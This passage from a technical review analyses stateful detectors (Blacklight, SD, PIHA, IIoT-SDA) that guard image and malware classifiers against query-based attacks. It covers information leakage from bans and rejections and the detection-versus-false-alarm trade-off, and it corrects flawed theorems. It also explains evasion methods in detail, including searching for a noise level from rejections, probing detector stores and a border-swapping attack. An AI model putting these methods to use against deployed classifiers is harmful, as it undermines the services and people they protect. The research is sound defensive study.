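Li and colleagues tried several ways of making queries less alike. In one test on CIFAR-10, they added Gaussian noise to every query. Without Blacklight, soft-label NES had a success rate of 85% with noise of 0.0001, 15% with noise of 0.005 and zero with noise of 0.05. They also used query blinding with random shifts, rotations and zooms. Blacklight detected every attack that would have succeeded.

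This is weaker evidence than it looks. The designers counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged at least one query before the attack ended, but one rejection among thousands of queries doesn't stop an attacker. They reported how many of these attacks would succeed without Blacklight, but not how many would succeed if Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged. The extra noise also hindered the attacker more than necessary. An attacker who strengthens the noise that NES already uses can account for it in the gradient estimate, whereas noise added on top adds error to the estimate.

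The designers came closer to the right test when they raised what they call the learning rate more than a thousandfold for NES. They describe this parameter as controlling the difference between neighbouring queries during gradient estimation. The attack stopped working, but Blacklight still detected every run. Stronger noise is unlikely to explain this result, since by the calculation above only thirty times the usual noise already leaves about 4 matches with windows of 20. A longer step explains it much better, because the noisy copies around each point would stay as close together as before.

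A larger perturbation budget helped some attackers. With budgets of up to 0.1, Blacklight detected all attacks on CIFAR-10. At 0.2, it detected all NES and ECO attacks but only 40% of Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks. When the designers reduced the number of matching hashes that Blacklight tolerates from 25 to 15, detection of the Boundary Attack rose to 95%, but detection of HopSkipJump stayed at 40% and the false-positive rate rose to 0.74%. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

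The most elaborate attack exploits Blacklight's design. Moving one value into another bin alters the hash of every window that contains it, so the attacker can destroy all the matches by changing one value per window. When the designers turned off the pixel salt, the attacker could find the bin width and window length by sending pairs of slightly different pictures and noting which pairs collided. This attack succeeded in up to 25% of attempts. With the salt on, it never succeeded, even when the designers gave the attacker the bin width, the window length and the distance the window moves. That attacker could change values by exactly 50, which moves them to another bin whatever the salt. The resulting queries evaded Blacklight but were so distorted that the answers no longer guided the search.

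In an earlier test, Li and colleagues had the attacker make the smallest changes that guarantee a limited overlap with all past queries. The accumulated changes exceeded the budget after 23 queries when the attacker allowed no shared hashes, and after 533 queries when it allowed up to 25.

But guaranteed evasion of Blacklight requires a larger change than attackers usually need. Moving one value in 20 by 50 steps gives a root-mean-square change of 0.044, close to the limit of 0.05 that the designers set for hard-label attacks such as HopSkipJump. Attackers can use a smaller change if they spread it over all the values, because many small changes cross as many bin edges as a few large ones of the same total size but have a much smaller root-mean-square. With windows of 20, random noise of 0.0084 is enough to lower the average overlap with a stored picture to 25, and slightly more noise puts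 most copies safely below that. Attackers don't need to know the salt, only how much noise to add, and Feng and colleagues later showed that attackers can learn the amount from the rejections.

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on attacks that use fewer queries. They started two attacks from examples computed on a substitute model, which reduced the average length to between 1,200 and 1,500 queries, and Blacklight detected about 99% of these attacks. To imitate more efficient attacks that didn't exist yet, they took evenly spaced queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of each type. With 10 left, it detected all the ECO attacks but only 48% of the Boundary attacks and 31% of the hard-label NES attacks. These shortened attacks may differ from new, more efficient ones, however, because the remaining queries were chosen by an attacker who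 could make thousands.

They then imagined an attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query. Using a standard white-box method called PGD, this attacker needed 3.1 queries on average, and 19% of the attacks finished undetected. Another method needed 6.3, and Blacklight detected every attack that used it.

### Waiting for the store to empty

If the defender empties the store once a day, an attacker can stop after each rejection and carry on after the next reset. Li and colleagues ran five attacks this way on CIFAR-10, 100 times each. HopSkipJump was the fastest, with an average of 1,121 queries and 1,092 resets, which would take three years at one reset a day. The Boundary Attack needed 2,285 resets, or more than six years, and hard-label NES needed 65,837, or 180 years.

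HopSkipJump's three years work out to about one query a day, so an attack that needs fewer queries would take much less time. In the SD tests by Feng and colleagues, the untargeted Square Attack on CIFAR-10 took fewer than 20 queries on average, which would take under three weeks at that rate. An attacker can also work on many unrelated pictures at once, since their queries don't collide, and finish them all in little more time than the slowest one takes. The wait is a real obstacle for someone who needs one particular targeted example soon, but less of an obstacle for someone who can plan ahead.

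### PIHA

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) returned to perceptual hashing, which had given Li and colleagues too many false alarms. Like Blacklight, PIHA keeps one store of hashes for all accounts and rejects queries that collide. To hash a picture, it smooths out fine noise, converts the picture to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, and computes local binary patterns in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. A local binary pattern records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself, so brightening the whole picture leaves the pattern largely unchanged. A query collides if its hash differs from a stored one by less than 5%.

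PIHA's hash is meant to withstand small perturbations and changes of colour. Choi and colleagues report that PIHA detected more attack queries than SD or Blacklight. Feng and colleagues' results with unmodified attacks suggest the opposite. HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Boundary all failed against PIHA, as they did against Blacklight, but the Square Attack succeeded against PIHA in 23% to 29% of attempts, depending on the images. Its successful runs took about three queries, so a detector had very few to compare.

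More surprisingly, NES succeeded in 14% of attempts on ImageNet and 39% on CelebA-HQ. The successful runs took about 9,300 queries on ImageNet and 7,900 on CelebA-HQ. The attackers stopped at the first collision, so PIHA must have missed thousands of near-identical queries in each of these runs. One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels in smooth areas, such as sky or skin, are almost equally bright, so a little noise can change which is brighter.

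### IIoT-SDA

The third detector protects a classifier that labels programs for industrial devices as malware or harmless. Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues call their method Stateful Query Analysis in *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (2022), while Feng and colleagues call it IIoT-SDA, after the industrial internet of things. According to *Deep Learning Based XIoT Malware Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, the method converts a program's bytecode into a greyscale image. Image classifiers and attacks on them can then work on programs too.

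IIoT-SDA combines parts of SD and Blacklight. As in SD, a trained encoder turns each query into a vector, and the detector keeps a separate store for each account. The encoder's contrastive loss uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data vary in each direction and how the directions are correlated. The detector compares each query with its 11 nearest neighbours (SD uses 50) and rejects the query if they are too close to it. Esmaeili and colleagues tested the detector on malware for ARM processors and report a detection rate of 93.1% over a wide range of adversarial examples.

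Standard attacks did much better against this detector than against Blacklight. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 91% for SurFree, 57% for Square and 10% for NES, all without a collision. Successful SurFree runs took 210 queries on average. HopSkipJump, QEBA and Boundary failed every time. The attackers changed the picture of the program directly, whereas someone with real malware would also have to keep the altered code running. But they used only one account, although the separate stores would let an attacker switch accounts, as with SD.

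## How much information a ban or a rejection gives away

Chen and colleagues, who designed SD, recognized that bans would give attackers some information about the secret encoder, and they estimated how much. They point out that an attacker sees only whether and when the service closes an account. The attacker can't obtain a picture's encoding or ask whether SD treats two pictures as similar.

### The information in a ban

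The simplest test uses one new account and 51 pictures. If the service closes the account, the last picture was too close to the other 50. The result gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

An attacker who keeps going after the 51st picture learns more. Suppose the attacker chooses each further picture so that, as far as the attacker can tell, it has a chance $p$ of causing a ban. The information in each outcome is the binary entropy

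$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p=1/2$ and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes predictable. On average the ban comes at the $(1/p)$-th of these queries, so its timing carries $H(p)/p$ bits. At $p=1/18$, each outcome is worth 0.31 bits and the ban takes 18 further queries on average. The attacker gets about 5.6 bits for 68 queries and one account.

Chen and colleagues chose 1/18 because it gives the most information per query. With a larger $p$, the attacker too often pays for 50 opening queries that reveal nothing. With a smaller $p$, most of the later queries have a predictable outcome. But an attacker who is short of accounts rather than queries should pick a smaller $p$:

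| Chance of a ban at each query | Average queries per account | Bits per account | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 52 | 2.0 | 0.038 |
| 1/18 | 68 | 5.6 | 0.082 |
| 1/100 | 150 | 8.1 | 0.054 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,050 | 11.4 | 0.011 |

For small $p$, each account gives away about $\log_2(1/p)+1.44$ bits. Halving $p$ adds only one bit, so patience helps the attacker only a little.

### Delayed bans

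The service can reveal less through the timing of a ban by closing accounts only at certain query counts. In one schedule that Chen and colleagues describe, it waits until the account's query count reaches the next power of two. If nobody sends more than $2^{20}$ queries (about a million), a ban can come at only 21 possible moments, so its timing reveals at most $\log_2 21\approx4.4$ bits. But an attacker may then get up to twice as many queries from each account, and so need as few as half as many accounts.

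Their other schedule allows bans at query numbers $50\times1.1^i$, for $i=1,2,\ldots$, so each is 10% higher than the one before. The limit rises to 6.7 bits, but the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries. The best attack in their study would still use up about 88 accounts instead of 97.

The 6.7 bits is more than the 5.6 bits available without a delay because the two figures are for different attackers. The 6.7 is a ceiling for an attacker willing to send up to a million queries from one account, and without a delay that attacker's ceiling would be about 20 bits. For the attacker who uses $p=1/18$, the 10% schedule cuts the information from 5.6 bits to about 3, and the power-of-two schedule cuts it to about 1.

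A delay hides when a collision happened, but the attacker can still find out whether it happened. Under the power-of-two schedule, the attacker sends the 51 test pictures followed by 13 unrelated ones, which brings the total to 64. If the account is still open, the 51st picture didn't collide. The delay raises the number of queries needed for a yes-or-no answer from 51 to 64.

Facebook has used a stronger form of concealment against phishing. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that ran 25 billion checks a day against spam, phishing and fake accounts. It hid a suspected phisher's messages from their targets but still showed them to the phisher, who had no obvious sign that the attack had failed. This works because a phisher needs someone else to receive the message. Someone attacking a classifier wants the answer itself, and will notice if the service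 withholds it, unless the service sends a false answer instead.

### The information in a rejection

Blacklight rejects a colliding query and leaves the account open. The attacker therefore learns whether each query collided, which is up to one bit of information, or about twelve times the 0.082 bits per query that SD reveals. Collecting 1,000 bits takes at least 1,000 queries against Blacklight, and about 12,200 queries and 180 accounts against SD.

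An attacker gets the full bit from a query only when a rejection is as likely as an answer. In an ordinary attack, where Blacklight rejects perhaps 98% of the queries, each outcome gives 0.14 bits on average. This is still more than SD's best case, and the attacker can raise it by spacing the queries so that about half of them collide.

Most of the twelvefold difference comes from SD's 50 opening queries, which an attacker has to repeat on every new account. Blacklight needs just one stored picture for a comparison. If it closed the account at every collision, the attacker would learn exactly as much per query but would need a new account each time. That would be a small obstacle for the attackers with many accounts whom Blacklight is designed to stop. The shared store and the rejections made Blacklight much easier to probe, although they also kept attackers from defeating it as easily by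 switching accounts.

### Why the attacker needs so little

Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need thousands of accounts. They assumed that the attacker would use the bans either to build a copy of the encoder or to attack it through yes-or-no queries, and that either would take tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. If each example is worth one bit and each account yields 5.6 bits, 10,000 examples would take about 1,800 accounts.

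But an attacker can evade the encoder without copying it. To run NES, for example, the attacker needs a single number, the amount of noise that keeps noisy copies of a picture from colliding. Feng and colleagues built their adaptive attack on this idea, and it raised the best success rate against Blacklight from 0% to at least 99% on each of three image collections. They assume only that collisions become rarer as the queries spread out.

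*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) draws a similar distinction for classifiers that divide inputs into two sets, one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The number of queries needed to reconstruct such a classifier's boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. The number needed to find an input that gets past the classifier with close to the smallest possible change need not, because the attacker doesn't have to learn most of the boundary. This shows that the number of queries needed to copy a secret function can be a very poor guide to the number needed to evade it. It doesn't prove anything about SD or Blacklight, since the pictures that collide with a given one may not form a convex set.

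A binary search finds a single number quickly. Suppose noisy copies of a picture stop colliding at a noise level of 0.0084, the level at which, by the approximate calculation given earlier, half of Blacklight's hashes still match with windows of 20. The attacker knows only that the level lies between 0 and 0.064, and always tries the middle of the remaining range:

| Noise tried | Result | Remaining range |
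|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | answered | 0 to 0.032 |
| 0.016 | answered | 0 to 0.016 |
| 0.008 | rejected | 0.008 to 0.016 |
| 0.012 | answered | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| 0.010 | answered | 0.008 to 0.010 |
| 0.009 | answered | 0.008 to 0.009 |

Six results narrow the range to a 64th of its original width. Ten would narrow it to about 0.00006.

Because the noise is random, a copy near the critical level may collide or get through by chance. The attacker can send 20 copies at each level and measure the share that collides. The whole search then takes 120 queries, which cost 18 cents at $1.50 per thousand. The copies rarely collide with one another, because independent noise leaves each copy farther from the other copies than from the original.

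The same search would work against SD but would take more queries. Because SD averages over 50 neighbours, the attacker needs a new account and 51 copies for each noise level. Six levels take about 300 queries and at most six accounts, compared with 1,800 accounts for copying the encoder. Even so, the search may not be worthwhile, because Feng and colleagues completed some attacks on SD with two or three accounts and no search.

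Some attacks, such as HopSkipJump, can require up to three searches instead of one, because the attacker has to choose the size of the noise, the length of the step, and the point at which to stop the binary search for the boundary. A more serious limit is that pictures may stop colliding only when they are too far apart to guide the attack, in which case the attacker has merely learned that the defence works. Keeping this spacing secret therefore matters less to a defender than whether an attack can still succeed at it.

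### What else the attacker can learn

The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. A single bit about the query store can determine the attacker's whole plan.

The attacker can find out whether the service has a detector by sending the same picture repeatedly. Blacklight rejects the second copy, and SD bans the account at the 51st. If nothing happens after a hundred copies, the service probably doesn't compare queries, though it may be reusing a saved answer for identical pictures. Changing one pixel slightly in each copy usually rules that out.

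Feng and colleagues used a two-account test on SD to find out whether accounts share a store. Once the detector has reacted to a picture on account A, the attacker tries the same picture on account B. If the detector reacts there too, changing accounts won't help, and the attacker has to space out the queries. The test takes only three queries against Blacklight.

The test can wrongly suggest that the stores are separate or that they are shared. SD's designers suggest clearing the stored queries after a detection. If a service did that with a shared store, B would get an answer and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the stores are separate. To avoid this, the attacker can send 30 copies from each of two accounts. Neither account reaches 51 copies, so a detector like SD will react only if it counts both accounts' copies together. A service might also block B because it has the same credit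 card or internet address as A, which would make the store look shared. The attacker can check for this by sending an unrelated picture from B first.

The attacker can also learn which features the detector compares by trying different edits. Suppose the attacker brightens a picture by 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. With Blacklight's bins of 50, each value has about a 20% chance of changing bins, so a window of 20 values stays the same with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Fewer than one of the 50 hashes should match, and Blacklight should accept the picture. PIHA should reject it, because brightening changes its hash very little. The attacker could tell the two detectors apart with one query, and a few dozen different edits would give a rough list of the changes that a detector misses.

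With a shared store, rejections can also reveal something about its contents, including pictures that other customers have sent.

Blacklight's secret salts don't prevent most of this. They keep the attacker from computing a fingerprint, but the attacker doesn't need to, because Blacklight computes one for every query and the response shows whether it collided. What the attacker has learned about spacing remains useful even if the salts are replaced whenever the store is emptied, because the amount of noise needed depends mainly on the bin width, the window length and the number of matching hashes that Blacklight tolerates, which don't change.

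### False answers instead of rejections

A service could try to hide collisions by giving false answers to the queries that collide instead of rejecting them. Feng and colleagues consider random labels and noisy probabilities as false answers, but argue that an attacker could recognise them from their distribution.

If the service answers collisions with random labels, the attacker can still detect them easily. The attacker takes a picture that the classifier clearly gets right, so a slightly noisy copy should get the same label. Suppose half of the copies collide and the service gives each of those one of ten labels at random. A wrong label almost certainly means a collision, and the right label makes one unlikely. Each answer reveals about 0.76 bits, compared with 1 bit for an open rejection. With 1,000 classes, it reveals 0.99 bits, because a random label is almost never right. Random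 labels conceal the most when there are only two classes, as in malware detection, where each answer reveals 0.31 bits. Even then, the attacker can repeat the test, because five random labels would all be right only one time in 32.

Noisy probabilities have a similar weakness. To spoil a gradient estimate, the noise has to be larger than the tiny real differences in probability between near-copies. An attacker who sends a few near-copies of an ordinary picture would notice the probabilities varying far more than they should.

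Feng and colleagues also object that random labels can give the attacker an adversarial example with almost no effort. If someone sends the same picture twice and the second answer is a random wrong label, the service has misclassified an unaltered picture. This is of little use to an attacker who needs an example that still fools the classifier after the store has been emptied. But if the service acts on each answer, for instance by letting a picture through a content filter, one wrong answer may be enough.

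Li and colleagues considered having Blacklight give misleading answers but decided against it. Carefully chosen false answers take more computation and record-keeping, and some may turn out to be correct and help the attacker. With ten classes, a random label is right a tenth of the time. False answers also make false alarms worse, because a customer who gets a random label has no reason to doubt it, while one whose query is rejected knows the answer is missing and can check the picture by hand.

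A service could make its false answers harder to spot by repeating the label of the stored picture that the query resembles. That label would be correct for the attacker's test picture, so the test above would reveal nothing. It would also be correct for most innocent near-duplicates, but wrong when two similar pictures belong to different classes, such as security camera frames taken just before and just after a person comes into view.

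## The theoretical limit between catching attacks and rejecting ordinary users

Once attackers know how far apart to keep their queries, the defender can raise the collision threshold. Attackers would then have to space their queries more widely, perhaps too widely to guide a search. But a higher threshold also rejects more ordinary customers' pictures, because these resemble one another to some degree too.

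Feng and colleagues measured Blacklight's false alarms on about a million pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. Blacklight flagged 0.2% of them at the default threshold, where a collision takes more than 25 matching hashes out of 50, and 0.9% when they lowered the requirement to about 15. According to the approximate formula for matching hashes, with windows of 20, this change raises the noise at which an average copy is right at the threshold from 0.0084 of the pixel range to 0.0144. The false alarms more than quadruple, while the attacker needs about 70% more noise, which most attackers in Feng and colleagues' tests could tolerate.

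At noise of 0.05, a copy shares an average of only 0.5 hashes with the original. Blacklight would miss more than half of these copies even if it rejected every query with even one matching hash.

### A toy detector that rounds every value

The same six researchers looked for a general limit on this compromise in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023). They began with a toy model in which a picture is a list of $d$ numbers. The feature extractor rounds each number to the nearest whole number, so every number falls into a bin one unit wide. The detector flags a query only if its rounded list is identical to a stored one. Each ordinary picture is drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on a different point with whole-number coordinates, so its rounded list usually differs from those of other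 ordinary pictures. The attacker takes an ordinary picture and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$, as in NES.

A noisy copy escapes if at least one of its values leaves its bin. The defender's best case is a picture that sits exactly in the middle of its bins, because each value then has to move by more than 0.5. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, one value stays in its bin with probability $2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1$, and all $d$ stay with that probability raised to the power $d$. The detection rate $\alpha^{det}$ (the share of attack queries flagged) and the false-positive rate $\alpha^{fp}$ therefore satisfy

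$$\alpha^{det}\leq 1-\Big[1-\big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1\big)^d\Big](1-\alpha^{fp}).$$

The published theorem mistakenly has $(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta))^d$ in place of the square bracket. This is the probability that every value leaves its bin, although only one needs to. The published inequality is still true, but with 3,072 values and noise as wide as a whole bin, the mistaken term is about $10^{-644}$, so the limit on detection is effectively 100%.

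The corrected formula gives a much tighter limit. These figures assume a negligible false-positive rate, and the second column converts the noise to Blacklight's bins of 50:

| Noise in bin widths | Noise on the 0–255 scale | Published limit | Corrected limit, CIFAR-10 | Corrected limit, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 100% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 0.12 | 6 | 100% | 91% | 1% |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 100% | 7% | 0% |
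| 0.20 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The limit drops so steeply because only one of thousands of values has to leave its bin. On CIFAR-10, an average of 0.002 values leave their bins at noise of 0.10, and 2.6 do at 0.15. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values, so the drop comes at lower noise.

Hooda and colleagues correctly conclude that a lower false-positive rate also lowers the limit on detection, but the effect in this formula is tiny. At noise of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, accepting 1% false positives raises the limit from 7.2% to 8.1%. The main trade-off is in the width of the bins, which the formula keeps fixed. With bins twice as wide, the detector would catch the attacker again, but each bin would then include several clouds of ordinary pictures.

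Real pictures are harder for the detector than the toy model because their values can lie anywhere in a bin, often close to an edge. If the values are spread evenly, a copy of a CIFAR-10 image with the usual NES noise of 0.001 keeps all 3,072 rounded values about four times in a million. A detector that required a perfect match would miss nearly every query of an ordinary attack, so Blacklight has to compare short windows and accept a partial match. Even so, in tests by Lee and colleagues, attackers avoided detection by Blacklight with noise of 4.0 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Both are less than a tenth of a bin, where the corrected limit is still above 98%.

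### A limit for other feature extractors

A second theorem by Hooda and colleagues drops the rounding and allows any feature extractor $H$ that satisfies

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\|\leq\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\leq K_U\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for all pairs of pictures. The features then always move at least $K_L$ times and at most $K_U$ times as far as the picture does. Let $\tau$ be the collision threshold and $M$ the average distance between two ordinary pictures.

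The argument has two steps. Two ordinary pictures always collide if they are closer than $\tau/K_U$, so a defender who wants few false positives can't set $\tau$ too high. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $M/t$ of pairs can be more than $t$ apart, which gives $\tau\leq K_U M/(1-\alpha^{fp})$. A noisy copy, for its part, can collide with the original only if the noise $\delta$ is no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Together,

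$$\alpha^{det}\leq P\left[\|\delta\|\leq\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right].$$

The proof is sound, but the limit is far too loose to matter. Gaussian noise has a length of about $\beta\sqrt d$, and $K_U/K_L$ is at least 1, so the limit stays at practically 100% until $\beta\sqrt d$ reaches $M$, where the noisy copy is as far from the original as an unrelated picture. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. If unrelated pictures typically differ by 0.3 per colour value, the limit falls noticeably below 100% only when the noise reaches about 0.3, which is six times the whole perturbation budget and 300 times the NES setting.

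The limit never constrains the detectors in this field. A positive $K_L$ requires that no two different pictures have the same features. SD's encoder compresses 3,072 numbers into 256, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different pictures identical features. Hashes of rounded values also give some different pictures identical features. In both cases $K_L$ is zero, so the limit is 100% at any noise level.

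### The measured trade-off

Hooda and colleagues ran experiments that are more informative than the theorems. They measured false positives for the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA on a random million pictures from Tiny Images and another million from ImageNet. PIHA was too slow for the full ImageNet set, so they ran it on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added Gaussian noise of four different strengths to 100 pictures and checked whether each copy collided with its original. They then varied the threshold across its range and plotted the detection rate against the false positive rate.

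In every case, more detection came with more false positives, and stronger noise worsened this tradeoff. PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on the small pictures. On ImageNet, both did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01. For Blacklight, this agrees with the approximate formula, which predicts only about 6 matching hashes out of 50 at that noise level. With 100 pictures, a measured detection rate near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

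Hooda and colleagues also tried to explain PIHA's better results through $K_U/K_L$. They added noise of 0.01 to each of 10,000 pictures and divided the change in the features by the change in the picture. PIHA's ratios were more spread out, which they took to hint at a larger $K_U/K_L$ and hence a higher limit on detection. This explanation is weak because a higher limit allows better detection but doesn't cause it, random noise rarely produces the extreme cases that define $K_U$ and $K_L$, and the detectors measure distance on different scales.

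### Why wider noise gives a worse direction

An attacker who widens the noise to avoid collisions also gets less useful gradient estimates. Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients with different amounts of noise, moved the pictures in the estimated directions, and measured how much the classifier's loss increased. The loss increased less when the noise was wider.

The theorem that they offer as an explanation is false. It takes a matrix $G$ whose $k$ rows are random noise vectors with standard deviation $\beta$, and treats $G\nabla$ as the estimate of the true gradient $\nabla$. According to the theorem, the length of $G\nabla$ is within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$ of the length of $\nabla$ with probability at least

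$$1-2\exp\left(-k-\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

This approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks. But all the entries of $G$ shrink with $\beta$, so the length of $G\nabla$ goes to zero. It is typically about $\beta\sqrt k$ times the length of $\nabla$, or 0.7% of it for $k = 50$ vectors and noise of $\beta = 0.001$. The proof bounds the probability that the estimate is too long, then doubles that bound to cover estimates that are too short, which are the ones that occur when $\beta$ is small.

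Rescaling $G$ wouldn't fix the explanation, because the theorem assumes the classifier's score is linear. If the score were linear, the NES formula would give an equally good direction at any width.

Wide noise makes the attacker's slope estimate less accurate because the score curves. Suppose that at distance $t$ from the picture in some direction, the score has changed by $t-10t^3$. The true slope at the picture is 1, but an attacker who queries the points at $t=s$ and $t=-s$ estimates it as $1-10s^2$. That is 0.999 for $s=0.01$, 0.9 for $s=0.1$ and 0.1 for $s=0.3$. At $s=0.4$ the estimate is $-0.6$, so the attacker moves the wrong way.

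There is also a random error, because a few dozen directions can't cover thousands of dimensions. Sending more queries reduces this error, but at the same width it doesn't remove the error from curvature.

### False alarms grow with the store

In the general theorem, a false positive is a collision between two ordinary pictures. A real service compares each query with everything in the store, so even a minute chance per pair adds up. If one pair collides with probability $p$ and the store holds $m$ pictures, the probability that an ordinary query collides with at least one of them is

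$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

Blacklight's rate of 0.2% with a million stored pictures implies a $p$ of about 2 in a billion. (If the store was filling up during the test, it was half full on average, and $p$ is closer to 4 in a billion.) At the raised threshold, $p$ is about 9 in a billion. For fuller stores, the formula gives:

| Pictures in the store | False positives, default threshold | False positives, raised threshold |
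|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 2% | 9% |
| 100 million | 18% | 60% |
| 300 million | 45% | 93% |

The last row is the daily load that Li and colleagues cite for Facebook. If the store started each day empty and filled evenly, Blacklight at its default threshold would reject about a quarter of the day's ordinary pictures.

The rows beyond a million are upper limits, because the formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to collide. Some kinds of picture are far more likely to collide than others, and once most of those are rejected, a fuller store adds fewer new false alarms. The true rates would have to be measured on a store of that size to find out how far below the formula they lie. The defender can also keep $m$ small by emptying the store more often, but this helps attackers who wait for a reset before each risky query.

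Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. With 10 million ordinary queries a day and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the defence rejects 20,000 ordinary queries. If someone also runs an attack of 1,500 queries and the defence catches every one, 93% of the day's rejections still affect ordinary users, so a single collision is a poor reason to ban anyone.

$p$ also depends on what customers send. In the Blacklight tests described earlier, the average false-positive rate was 0.37% both for a million varied ImageNet pictures and for sets of 80,000 Flickr photographs that shared a keyword. Each Flickr photograph had less than a tenth as many others to collide with, so a pair with the same keyword must have been about 12 times as likely to collide as a pair from ImageNet. For "snail", the worst keyword, a pair was about 34 times as likely to collide.

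*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports a much larger gap for NeuralHash, a function that Apple designed to recognise known illegal images. Its hashes have 96 bits, so if they behaved like random numbers, it would take about $2^{48}$ pictures, or 280 trillion, to find two with the same hash. Using only photographs of faces, the researchers found several such pairs after about 65,000 pictures. That many pictures form 2.1 billion pairs, which puts $p$ at roughly one in a billion instead of one in $2^{96}$. NeuralHash isn't an attack detector, but a detector's false-positive rate measured on a varied collection may likewise be far too optimistic for a service whose customers all send the same kind of picture, such as faces or number plates.

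### Ordinary traffic that repeats itself

Some customers, such as the owners of security cameras, routinely send nearly identical images. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of 50 camera stills each. At its default settings, Blacklight caught every attack sequence, but it also flagged all 100 camera sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. After they tuned it for accuracy, mainly by making its bins narrower, it flagged none of the camera sequences but caught only 53% of the attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet.

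Lee and colleagues' default version of Blacklight may have been unusually sensitive. It also flagged 18 of 100 sequences of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, or about 0.4% of queries, a rate similar to the one Li and colleagues found only after sending a million pictures. Lee and colleagues were also comparing Blacklight with a detector of their own. But their result for camera stills is to be expected from Blacklight's design. Unlike the celebrity videos, frames of a motionless scene may differ only by the camera's noise. When that difference is one step on the 0-to-255 scale, the approximate formula gives about 36 matching hashes with windows of 20, well above the limit of 25. An attacker who spaces queries just widely enough to avoid collisions sends pictures that are less alike than these frames, so no similarity threshold can catch the attacker without also flagging the camera.

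Plain backgrounds cause a milder version of the problem. Li and colleagues lengthened Blacklight's windows from 20 to 50 values for handwritten digits because those pictures are mostly black. If two products in a shop's catalogue are photographed on the same pure white background and half of the windows contain only that background, the pictures share half of their hashes and, by the formula given earlier, collide about 44% of the time.

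A service could exempt a camera's account from the check, but an attacker who opened or took over such an account could then send near-copies freely. To tell attacks from ordinary use, the defender needs information besides similarity, such as how the classifier's probabilities change from one query to the next.

### The room left for attackers

The classifier, the detector and the threshold determine whether any noise level both avoids most collisions and gives a useful direction. The theorems don't show whether such a level exists, because the general limit is 100% at all the relevant noise levels and the result about gradients is wrong. The measured curves don't show it either, because they give the increase in loss after a single estimate, whereas an attacker can make many estimates, replace queries that collide, and use more queries for each direction.

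For Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the approximate formula gives a critical noise of about a sixth of the perturbation budget, which leaves a wide range of noise levels between the two. Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against both Blacklight and PIHA at their default thresholds, which confirms that some usable noise levels exist there.

Attackers may also be able to avoid the trade-off by making queries look different without widening the noise. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DazzlePatch. During the search, the attacker replaces the borders of the picture and runs a standard attack on the central patch. Restoring the original borders at the end brings the picture back within the perturbation budget. Ali and colleagues report that this substantially reduced detection and increased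 attack success against several stateful defences. The attacker still gives up some accuracy, because the new borders may affect the classifier's answers and the finished picture has to fool it without them. But the noise in the centre can stay as narrow as in the standard attack.

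## Experiments in which attackers learn from rejections

In its designers' tests, Blacklight stopped every attack once it rejected the queries it detected. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, got past it by changing one number in the NES attack. In the final version of the study, they generalized this into a method called oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), in which the attacker learns from rejections how far apart queries must be to avoid detection.

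### Wider noise without feedback

The first experiments involved no learning. Feng and colleagues ran untargeted NES with soft labels and four fixed amounts of noise against Blacklight at its default settings. They attacked 500 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, allowed about 13,000 queries for each, and measured how many pictures the classifier still got right. Without an attack, it got 91.7% and 78.3% right. The expected matches in this table come from the approximate formula for Blacklight's hashes given earlier, and a query collides if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match:

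| Noise as a share of the range | Expected matches, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 | Expected matches, ImageNet | Accuracy left, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 | 82.2% | 41 | 73.0% |
| 0.005 | 33 | 70.4% | 18 | 23.0% |
| 0.01 | 22 | 6.4% | 6 | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | under 1 | 6.8% | 0 | 50.0% |

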